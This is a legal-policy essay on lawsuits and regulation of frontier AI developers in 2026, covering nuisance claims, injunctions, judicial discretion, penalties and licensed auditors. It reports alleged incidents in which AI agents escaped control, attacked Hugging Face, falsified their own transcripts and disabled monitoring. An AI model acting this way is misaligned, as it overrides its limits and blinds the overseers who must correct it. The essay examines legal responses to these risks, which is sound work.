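Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Attorney General James Uthmeier treats ChatGPT as a defective product that harms its users, especially children. He sued after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

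Florida's case is closer than California's to ordinary product litigation because it involves identifiable users, past injuries and a product on sale. But on 28 September Uthmeier also asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists five further requests, including bans on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and on misrepresenting its safety.

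The request to stop development is the hardest to justify from the original complaint, because a ban on new models would not protect a child who uses the existing one. Uthmeier tried to justify it by citing OpenAI's recent security incidents and Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, he called it a "rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". That overstates OpenAI's position, since Pusateri said the company supported policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

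On the Friday before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The voluntary pause makes an emergency order less urgent, but OpenAI can end the pause when it decides that its safeguards are good enough. An injunction would leave that decision to someone else. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

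Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge could easily write that order but would struggle to enforce it, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

### What counts as a public nuisance

A public nuisance traditionally meant something like a blocked highway or a polluted river. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares, such as safety. In California, deciding whether the interference is unreasonable involves weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct, and the nuisance must also affect a community or a considerable number of people. The plaintiff also has to connect the defendant to the problem. A private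 person who sues normally needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's, but a public official does not.

California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. California would not have to wait for such attacks if the danger itself is a nuisance. Courts have long accepted that a store of explosives near houses can be a nuisance before it explodes. OpenAI could answer that safety testing has great social value, since a company that never tests a model's hacking skills will not know how dangerous the model is. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI could have run the same tests with better containment.

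States and cities have sued entire industries for public nuisance, with mixed results. A trial judge in Oklahoma ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the opioid crisis, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the judgment in 2021. It held that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls a product after selling it. In 2022 a federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two Ohio counties about $650 million. Two years later Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute barred such claims.

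Courts in California have been more receptive. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found Walgreens liable for filling suspicious opioid prescriptions, and the company later settled for about $230 million. But in 2021 another California judge had ruled for opioid manufacturers because the plaintiffs had not connected misleading marketing to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

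Opioid companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion nationwide, so lawsuits based on a disputed legal theory can still extract large sums. Much of that money came from companies that chose to settle before an appeals court had ruled on the theory.

The Oklahoma court's objection about control has little force against California's suit, because OpenAI was running the experimental models itself and could have changed the test environment or turned it off. Florida's claim is more vulnerable to the objection because it concerns what customers do with a product. But OpenAI has more control over ChatGPT than a drug company has over a pill, since the model runs on computers that OpenAI owns or rents, and OpenAI can alter it after people have started using it.

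### Asking a court to freeze the industry

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence, using AI to improve AI, and deploying systems that hack other computers or can escape their developers' control.

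The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, so they have to show a loss of money or property. They claim to have diverted resources from other work to address threats from AI, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's spending of this kind can count as such a loss.

Proving that the companies broke the law will be harder. No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to argue that existing policies on safety, nuisance and computer access do. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the state's Supreme Court said that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid conduct that the legislature has permitted. Developers can argue that SB 53 permits frontier development as long as they publish their safety plans and report incidents. The nonprofits can reply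 that regulating one aspect of an activity does not make every version of it lawful. The court in *Cel-Tech* also distinguished between permitting an activity and failing to ban it.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and the 25% chance of a disastrous outcome that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025. Such statements make it difficult for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But Altman was speaking before any of OpenAI's current models existed, and Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general. A judge can't tell from either statement how likely a particular company's next model is to cause a catastrophe.

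### A small chance of destroying the world

Judges have sometimes stopped dangerous activities before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill and remove the waste, even though the operator had state permits. The court found a leak or explosion likely enough to justify the order. Justice Howard Ryan, agreeing with the result, added that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe.

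In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a court to take this idea much further. They sued the US Department of Energy and others to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. They feared it might create a black hole, or another exotic form of matter, that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had concluded there was no danger.

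In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics, 16 days after the collider circulated its first beam. She ruled that the environmental law Sancho and Wagner relied on did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that Wagner had only a speculative fear of harm and that an order against the American government would not stop a European machine.

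Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It reasoned that a complainant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the feared harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. This is a sensible minimum, because without it anyone could stop any project by imagining a terrible enough result.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered what a judge should do if such a suit got past these obstacles. Cost-benefit analysis fails if the loss of humanity counts as infinite, because even the most absurd theory with a probability above zero would then justify an injunction. Expert witnesses would only partly solve the problem, because the people who understood the physics best mostly belonged to a profession that wanted the collider to run, and a judge could not check their calculations.

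Johnson proposed that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the safety work might contain mistakes, and whether loyalty or self-interest could have made the scientists overconfident. A judge can also consider whether the argument for safety has changed. A 2003 safety study for CERN relied on the theory that tiny black holes would evaporate. After critics questioned how certain that was, physicists added an argument in 2008 that very dense stars have survived long bombardment by cosmic rays. The new argument may well be stronger, but the need for it shows that the earlier one was incomplete.

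Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the possibility of a mistake into a formula. If a is the chance that a safety argument is sound, the total chance of disaster is

a × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − a) × (risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such reports contains a serious flaw, and the risk if this report is flawed is one in 1,000. The second part of the formula, the risk from a flawed report, is then one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's own figure. The expected loss is again about $82 billion, far more than the collider cost to build. A judge who took this arithmetic literally would have stopped the experiment because of two invented probabilities. The formula is more useful for deciding how closely to examine a safety argument than for deciding the case.

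Johnson's questions suit AI better than they suit particle physics. A judge who cannot evaluate a model can still find out whether a developer's earlier assurances proved wrong, whether its safety staff hold valuable shares in the company, and what happened to employees who objected. California's complaint already contains evidence of this kind. Besides alleging losses of control, it quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

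AI plaintiffs also have a stronger case than Sancho and Wagner on the facts. Cosmic rays had been producing collisions like the collider's throughout the Earth's history without destroying it, but there is no similar evidence that superintelligence is safe. Unlike CERN, which denied any danger, AI developers themselves warn of the dangers of their technology, and smaller AI failures have already happened.

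The appeals court's point about control is still a problem, because stopping one developer does not stop the others. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An injunction against one of them would lower that to about 3.9%, or by less if its rivals sped up to win its customers. The nonprofits avoid some of this problem by suing five companies together. A joint order might also be legally safer for the companies than a voluntary agreement, since Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down. But a San Francisco judge has no power over a developer in China, just as the judge in Hawaii had none over CERN.

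## How much discretion to leave judges

A judge who hears a case like California's against OpenAI may have to decide what the law's vague terms mean, whether the state has proved the technical facts, whether to order the company to stop, and how much it should pay. A legislature can settle most of each choice in advance or leave it almost entirely to the judge. It can treat the four choices differently, because a mistake about a fine is much easier to correct than a mistake about a dangerous training run.

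### What a vague term means

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what a court will require of them, and the court then has to work out the answer. Rules therefore make most sense when the same question comes up often. Write R and S for the cost of creating a rule and a standard, and r and s for the cost each time somebody applies them. If the law applies n times, the rule is cheaper when

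n × (s − r) > R − S.

Suppose it costs officials $20 million to write a detailed rule listing the tests a model must pass, or $1 million to write a standard that just requires "reasonable safeguards." Applying the rule costs $50,000 each time, while applying the standard costs $1 million. The rule therefore saves $950,000 per use and takes 20 uses to recover the extra $19 million spent writing it. If five developers each train three large models a year, the law applies 15 times a year, so the rule is cheaper if its tests stay useful for ten years but not if they last only one.

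A limit on computing power costs far less to write than a list of tests because computing power is easier to measure than danger. At $2 million, the limit would pay for itself by the second use. But the relationship between computing power and danger changes over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold in California's SB 53. About four months later, it would also fall below the 10²⁵ limit in the Sanders and Casar bill.

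This may already have happened. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), it is unclear from public data whether the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If it took fewer, SB 53's duty to report incidents would not cover it. The Institute recommends requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size.

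"Reasonable safeguards" would not go out of date in the same way, since a court in 2030 could require precautions that nobody had thought of in 2026. But a developer cannot look up what the phrase requires. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of developing models without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". A court may eventually decide that this meant, for example, a test computer with no internet connection and a person watching the logs, but only long after the tests are over. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires before they act.

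Kaplow also distinguished between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. A rule can be more detailed than a single number. SB 53 currently makes developers judge whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can do with confidence. The institute would replace this test with observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. State officials could add new kinds of event by regulation, and developers would also have to report anything they considered important to public safety.

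The EU has a similar problem with the term "serious incident". The AI Act's definition covers serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. European judges consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, so they might well agree with the Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The Institute suspects that OpenAI did not report the May incident partly because the law was unclear.

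When the penalty is prison, the US Constitution limits how vague a law can be. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". It found that judges could not apply the phrase consistently. The Sanders and Casar bill, which sets sentences of up to 20 years, would face the same objection if its terms were as vague.

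### Judges or agencies

An agency can sometimes make a vague law clearer by publishing its own interpretation. Until 2024, federal judges normally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

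Suppose Congress banned systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research, and a new department defined this as at least tripling its speed. Before *Loper Bright*, a judge would probably have accepted that figure. Now one judge could decide that doubling is enough while another requires a tenfold increase, and developers would not know which was right until a higher court ruled. Judges may be less exposed than officials to pressure from the president or the industry, but few of them know how fast AI research normally moves.

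Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by telling the department to define the term. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that a statute can delegate that choice to an agency. The judge then checks only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The ruling applies to federal agencies. California's courts were already deciding case by case how much weight to give a state agency's interpretation.

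### Who softens a law that forbids too much

Almost any law forbids some harmless conduct, because legislators cannot foresee every case. Landes and Posner argued that public enforcers limit the damage by ignoring harmless violations. For example, police overlook minor traffic offences, and air traffic controllers let airlines break landing-distance rules that are stricter than safety requires.

Suppose a ban on AI that evades shutdown covers both a company that trains such a system to sell and a university that builds a tiny one to study the problem. The fine and the cost of proving the case are the same for both. In Landes and Posner's model, an ideal public enforcer would pursue the company and ignore the university, since punishing the university prevents no harm. A bounty hunter would sue both, because each case earns the same amount.

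Hanson wants only judges to keep much discretion. The law could still favour some people or acts, but legislators would have to say so openly. He thinks bad laws should be changed, not left for the police to ignore. He admits in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* that citizens may prefer laws that officials quietly leave unenforced, and he adds in his slides that most people expect discretion to work in their favour.

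Changing a bad law takes time, however. Illinois legislators took more than a year to amend their biometric law after the White Castle ruling. Amendments can also create new loopholes. If drafters exempt "safety research" from a ban, developers have a reason to describe ordinary product work that way, but a narrower exemption may exclude the university again.

Judges, rather than prosecutors, could excuse harmless violations, but they would do so later and at greater expense. Suppose bounty hunters find 100 violations, 90 of them harmless, and the defendant in each harmless case spends $500,000 before a judge dismisses it. Those defendants spend $45 million in total, even though they all win. A prosecutor could have reviewed and closed the same 90 cases in a few weeks. To reduce this cost, a statute could let judges dismiss harmless violations at the start. The Model Penal Code, an influential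 draft criminal law published by American legal scholars in 1962, has a provision of this kind for conduct that did not threaten the harm the law was meant to prevent. New Jersey and Hawaii have adopted versions of it.

Landes and Posner argued that giving judges the power to refuse bad cases simply shifts discretion from one set of officials to another. If we trust judges to do this, they added, we can keep public prosecutors and let judges control them. That works when officials harass a company, but not when they protect one, because a judge can throw out a case but cannot start one. Landes and Posner mention examples of both problems, including governments that enforced tax law more harshly against political opponents and laws enforced against every competitor except one.

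Hanson's claim is therefore partly right. Judges explain their decisions in public, while a prosecutor can quietly decline to bring a case, so moving discretion to judges makes favouritism easier to see. That may be worth the extra cost when a powerful developer has friends in government. But a sensible prosecutor better protects a small laboratory that has technically broken a badly drafted ban, because the laboratory may not reach a judge for a year.

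### How much judges differ

Hanson's scheme also assumes that judges use their discretion reasonably well. In a 1974 experiment, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in and around New York the same case files and asked them to choose sentences. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge should see a similar mix. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) used this to compare federal judges before and after sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. The expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11%. Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges roughly doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Guidelines seem to make judges more consistent, though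 they do not ensure that the sentences are correct.

The differences can be much larger in asylum cases. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007) found that Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and decide large numbers of cases quickly, so a federal judge with months to consider an AI case may do better. But there might be only a few such cases in a decade, too few to measure a judge's bias.

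If plaintiffs can choose the judge, even random differences between judges become a bias in their favour. By 2021 patent owners were filing almost a quarter of all American patent suits with one federal judge in Waco, Texas. Bounty hunters would do the same. Suppose ten judges convict, on average, 50% of guilty developers and 10% of innocent ones, but one of them convicts 90% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent. Hunters would take every case to that judge. The gap between the conviction rates of guilty and innocent developers, which determines deterrence, would still be 40 percentage points, but innocent developers would be convicted five times as often. The court in Waco began distributing its patent cases among several judges in 2022, and an AI law could require random assignment from the start.

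### Whether the technical facts are true

A legislature can reduce arguments about evidence by telling the judge what to infer from a simple fact. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer try to show otherwise. A presumption that the developer could not rebut would be quicker to apply, but it would treat a large, harmless weather model as dangerous if the law covered such models.

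Without a presumption, the plaintiff has to prove the danger from records the developer controls. Those records may be unreliable even if the developer is honest. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Associated Press reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI later found that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A useful compromise would be to presume the worst about any period for which the developer has no trustworthy logs. This would give developers a reason to keep logs that their models could not alter.

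The judge also needs to know how certain to be. Write A for the cost of stopping a harmless training run, B for the cost of letting a dangerous one continue, and P for the probability that the run is dangerous. Stopping it is the better choice when P × B > (1 − P) × A, or

P > A ÷ (A + B).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil cases. If stopping a harmless run costs $100 million and allowing a dangerous one costs $900 million, the threshold falls to 10%. If allowing a dangerous run instead costs $82 billion, the earlier figure for a tiny chance of extinction, the threshold falls to about 0.12%, and a judge would have to stop almost any run that somebody credibly questioned. A judge left to choose the cost of allowing a dangerous run would therefore be choosing the outcome, so the legislature should set the threshold. It can set a low threshold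 for a short pause and require proof beyond reasonable doubt for prison.

Federal judges can get help with the science by appointing their own experts, who do not depend on either side for fees or instructions. Judges seldom do this. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges in the early 1990s, about four in five had never appointed an expert. The best-known example came in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer asked four scientists whether silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system. They found no convincing evidence that the implants did, but took two years to report. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy because of the lawsuits.

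A forbidden training run could finish in 90 days, so an AI court could not wait that long for expert advice. It could keep a list of experts who have disclosed their ties to developers and agreed to work at short notice. The experts would advise on narrow questions, such as whether a model could have reached the internet, and both sides could question them in court. A judge who simply adopted the experts' answer to the whole case would be letting people who were not appointed as judges decide it.

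Specialist courts build up expertise over many cases, and Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal also puts economists and other experts on the panel beside a lawyer. Frontier AI would probably not produce enough cases to justify a separate court, but a legislature could train a small group of existing judges. Specialists may also become too attached to their subject. The Federal Circuit, which has heard nearly all American patent appeals since 1982, came to approve injunctions against infringers almost automatically, until the Supreme Court stopped it in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006).

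### Whether to order a stop

In *eBay*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has proved a violation is not automatically entitled to an injunction. The plaintiff must show that

- it has suffered an injury that cannot be undone;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

Judges then became less willing to stop infringers. Christopher Seaman (2016) found that they granted about 73% of requests for permanent injunctions in patent cases between 2006 and 2013.

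The same approach can apply when the government breaks a public law. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy had dropped bombs into the sea near Puerto Rico during training without the permit that water pollution law required. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue, because the bombs had not measurably harmed the water. The Supreme Court agreed that he had that choice. Similarly, if an AI developer forgot to renew a licence for a safe model, stopping its work for months would achieve little.

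When a training run is dangerous, this weighing of interests tends to favour the developer. The developer's losses are certain and easy to calculate, while the danger is disputed and may never materialise. An unsure judge will find it easier to defend a decision that avoids a known loss of $100 million than one that guards against a disaster of uncertain probability.

Congress can remove a judge's discretion to refuse an injunction. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), a federal agency had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when scientists discovered a small fish, the snail darter, in the river. The Endangered Species Act required agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species, and filling the reservoir would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. The trial judge refused to stop a project that was almost complete. The Supreme Court ruled six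 to three that the law required an injunction, because Congress had already decided that the species came first. In the Navy's case, the Court distinguished the two laws, reasoning that a permit or a fine could still achieve the water law's purpose, whereas only an injunction could save the fish.

Within five months, Congress amended the act so that a committee of senior officials could grant exemptions. The committee refused one for Tellico, but Congress then exempted the dam directly, and the agency filled the reservoir in November 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers. A strict AI law could be weakened in the same way, with a developer lobbying for an exemption as soon as it lost in court. Even so, the injunction delayed the dam by well over a year, far longer than a 90-day training run.

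Drafters who want a mandatory order have to word it carefully. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a wartime price-control law said that if a business broke the rules, "a permanent or temporary injunction, restraining order, or other order shall be granted". The Supreme Court still let a judge refuse an injunction against a department store that had made honest mistakes, partly because "other order" left room for something milder. The word "shall" is not enough. A clause for AI might read:

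> If the court finds that the defendant is training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations without a licence, the court must order the training to stop immediately. The court must not substitute another order, weigh the cost of stopping against any other interest, or suspend the order during an appeal.

The judge would still have to decide whether the developer had crossed the limit and had a licence, so the clause needs a test as clear as the number of operations. If it required judges to stop "unsafe" training, the parties would just argue over what "unsafe" means. Strict wording also doesn't settle every conflict with other laws. The Supreme Court had enforced such a command at Tellico, but in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007) it limited the same command to actions over which an agency has discretion, because another statute required that the agency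 "shall" approve the action in question.

California has a useful compromise for temporary orders. Its Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if a government sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms.

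This presumption could help Bonta if he sought a temporary order against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions. It would not help the nonprofits that, as Swenson reported, want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. Private plaintiffs in California must also normally guarantee to cover the defendant's losses if a temporary order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost the five companies $100 million a day, a 30-day order could require a $3 billion guarantee, and a judge who set it that high would effectively be refusing the order.

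A short pause in training is easier to reverse than most injunctions. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one. A law could therefore reasonably require an automatic pause of perhaps two weeks once a developer has crossed a numerical limit without a licence, and let the judge weigh all the interests before extending it. The developer would lose two weeks' use of its chips and perhaps some of its lead over competitors. If the judge later found a mistake, the state could compensate the developer.

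### How much to charge

Even a fixed penalty per violation, which seems to leave the least discretion, requires someone to decide what counts as a violation. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or $5,000 for each violation they both committed. Besides the 80 losses of control, he alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK. The last row of this table is hypothetical.

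| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person who read a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $5 billion |

The law is the same in every row, but counting agents instead of incidents makes the penalty almost nine times larger. At $3.5 million, it is still little more than 1% of the $300 million that a forbidden training run was worth in the earlier example. Counting readers would produce a penalty that even a large developer would notice.

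California's courts have used the last method. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court said that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the false claims, not on how many the seller made. More recently, a trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved some of the conversations. The method makes sense for advertising, where each listener may be a victim. It works less well for a cyberattack by AI agents, since a company could run the same attack with seven agents or 7,000.

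The $2,500 penalty is also a maximum. The judge must consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant owns. This lets a judge avoid an absurd total like the one White Castle faced, but not raise the penalty for a single grave violation above $2,500.

The European Commission chooses a single fine, up to the AI Act's ceiling, rather than multiplying a fixed amount by the number of violations. It has to consider the seriousness and length of the violation, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made. It can therefore fine a developer more for one catastrophic mistake than for 700 trivial ones. But a developer with a turnover of €20 billion knows only that its fine will be between nothing and €600 million.

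A penalty schedule can narrow such a range. American sentencing guidelines for companies start with a base fine and multiply it by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on the company's culpability. Involving senior managers or obstructing an investigation raises the multiplier, while reporting the offence and cooperating lower it. With a base fine of $500 million, the final fine could range from $25 million to $2 billion, but the company can estimate where it will fall. A schedule for AI could add points for ignoring earlier escapes and subtract them for stopping a run voluntarily. However, schedules give more power to whoever chooses the charges, because the charge determines the starting point.

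Written reasons let others check whether a judge has applied the schedule properly. American federal judges have to explain a sentence outside the guideline range, and an appeals court can overturn the sentence if it is unreasonable. But appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge, on the amount of a civil penalty as well as on sentences, so two quite different penalties for similar conduct may both be upheld.

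The EU's courts have more power over the Commission's fines because they can set a new amount themselves. In 2022 the EU's General Court, which hears these challenges first, disagreed with part of the Commission's case against Google over its Android phone software and lowered the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. In a 2007 cartel case it slightly increased the fine on the chemical company BASF. The risk of a higher fine discourages weak appeals, but to set a new amount, the court has to repeat some of the Commission's work.

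Full review can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and Intel finally defeated the fine in 2024. A company that appeals such a fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so the money remains available even if the company later fails. An AI law that allowed long appeals over penalties would need the same protection, especially for young developers, which might spend their investors' money before the courts settled on a figure.

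## Dividing the work among private parties, regulators and courts

A law can divide the four tasks among several parties, as the False Claims Act does with whistleblowers, the government and judges. Recent proposals for AI add another participant, a private company that inspects developers under a government licence.

### Private checkers with a public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed having a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Each body would audit its developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If they did, nobody could sue them for damages when a customer misused their models, unless the developers themselves had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

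Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where the victim of a phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also worries that juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases reached them. The telephone comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request and a phone company has no similar control over its callers.

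The protection would not cover harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own tests, the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered. It would not block suits under consumer protection statutes either. But a private body could withdraw its certificate from a developer with poor containment, which would end the developer's protection against misuse claims.

If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. Ball intends this to stop developers from crowding into the most lenient body, because each could lose its protection over another's accident. But there are so few frontier developers that a lenient body might have only two clients, and neither would have much to fear from the other. The commission might also hesitate to punish a careful client for another client's disaster. Ball accepts that revocation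 is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would make checking compulsory. Under her "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the government would set the required results instead of the methods. It might require that a model not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would work out the tests, and every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and satisfy it. A private regulator whose methods missed the government's target could lose its licence.

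The nearest precedent is FINRA, a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several private regulators so that they compete to invent better tests and the government can close one without leaving its clients unsupervised.

Hadfield argues that officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. That is difficult when the result is the absence of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a lax private regulator lets each client run a 1% chance of disaster per year, while a strict one allows only 0.1%. If each has five clients for ten years, the strict one has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). To tell them apart, officials would have to look at near misses or repeat some tests themselves, which requires much of the expertise that the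 scheme was supposed to supply.

### What legislators enacted in 2026

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for choosing and removing them. A developer may pay an auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

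The bill began much closer to Ball's proposal. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's source. An early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one gave them only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and no developer has to hire an auditor. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit, but a lenient auditor can no longer defeat an injured person's claim.

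The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check an AI developer's internal controls for compliance with Californian law. They may not audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. An auditor's employee may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that provision.

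Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor delivers its findings to the developer, and the act does not require the auditor to report violations to the state.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the results. This gives the attorney general evidence that might otherwise stay inside the company. But a company with a vague framework will pass the audit easily, and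 a yearly audit may come months after a 90-day training run has ended.

DLA Piper (2026) reported that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification, and that a draft federal bill would have the government license auditors. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft, released in June, also provided for audits twice a year and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

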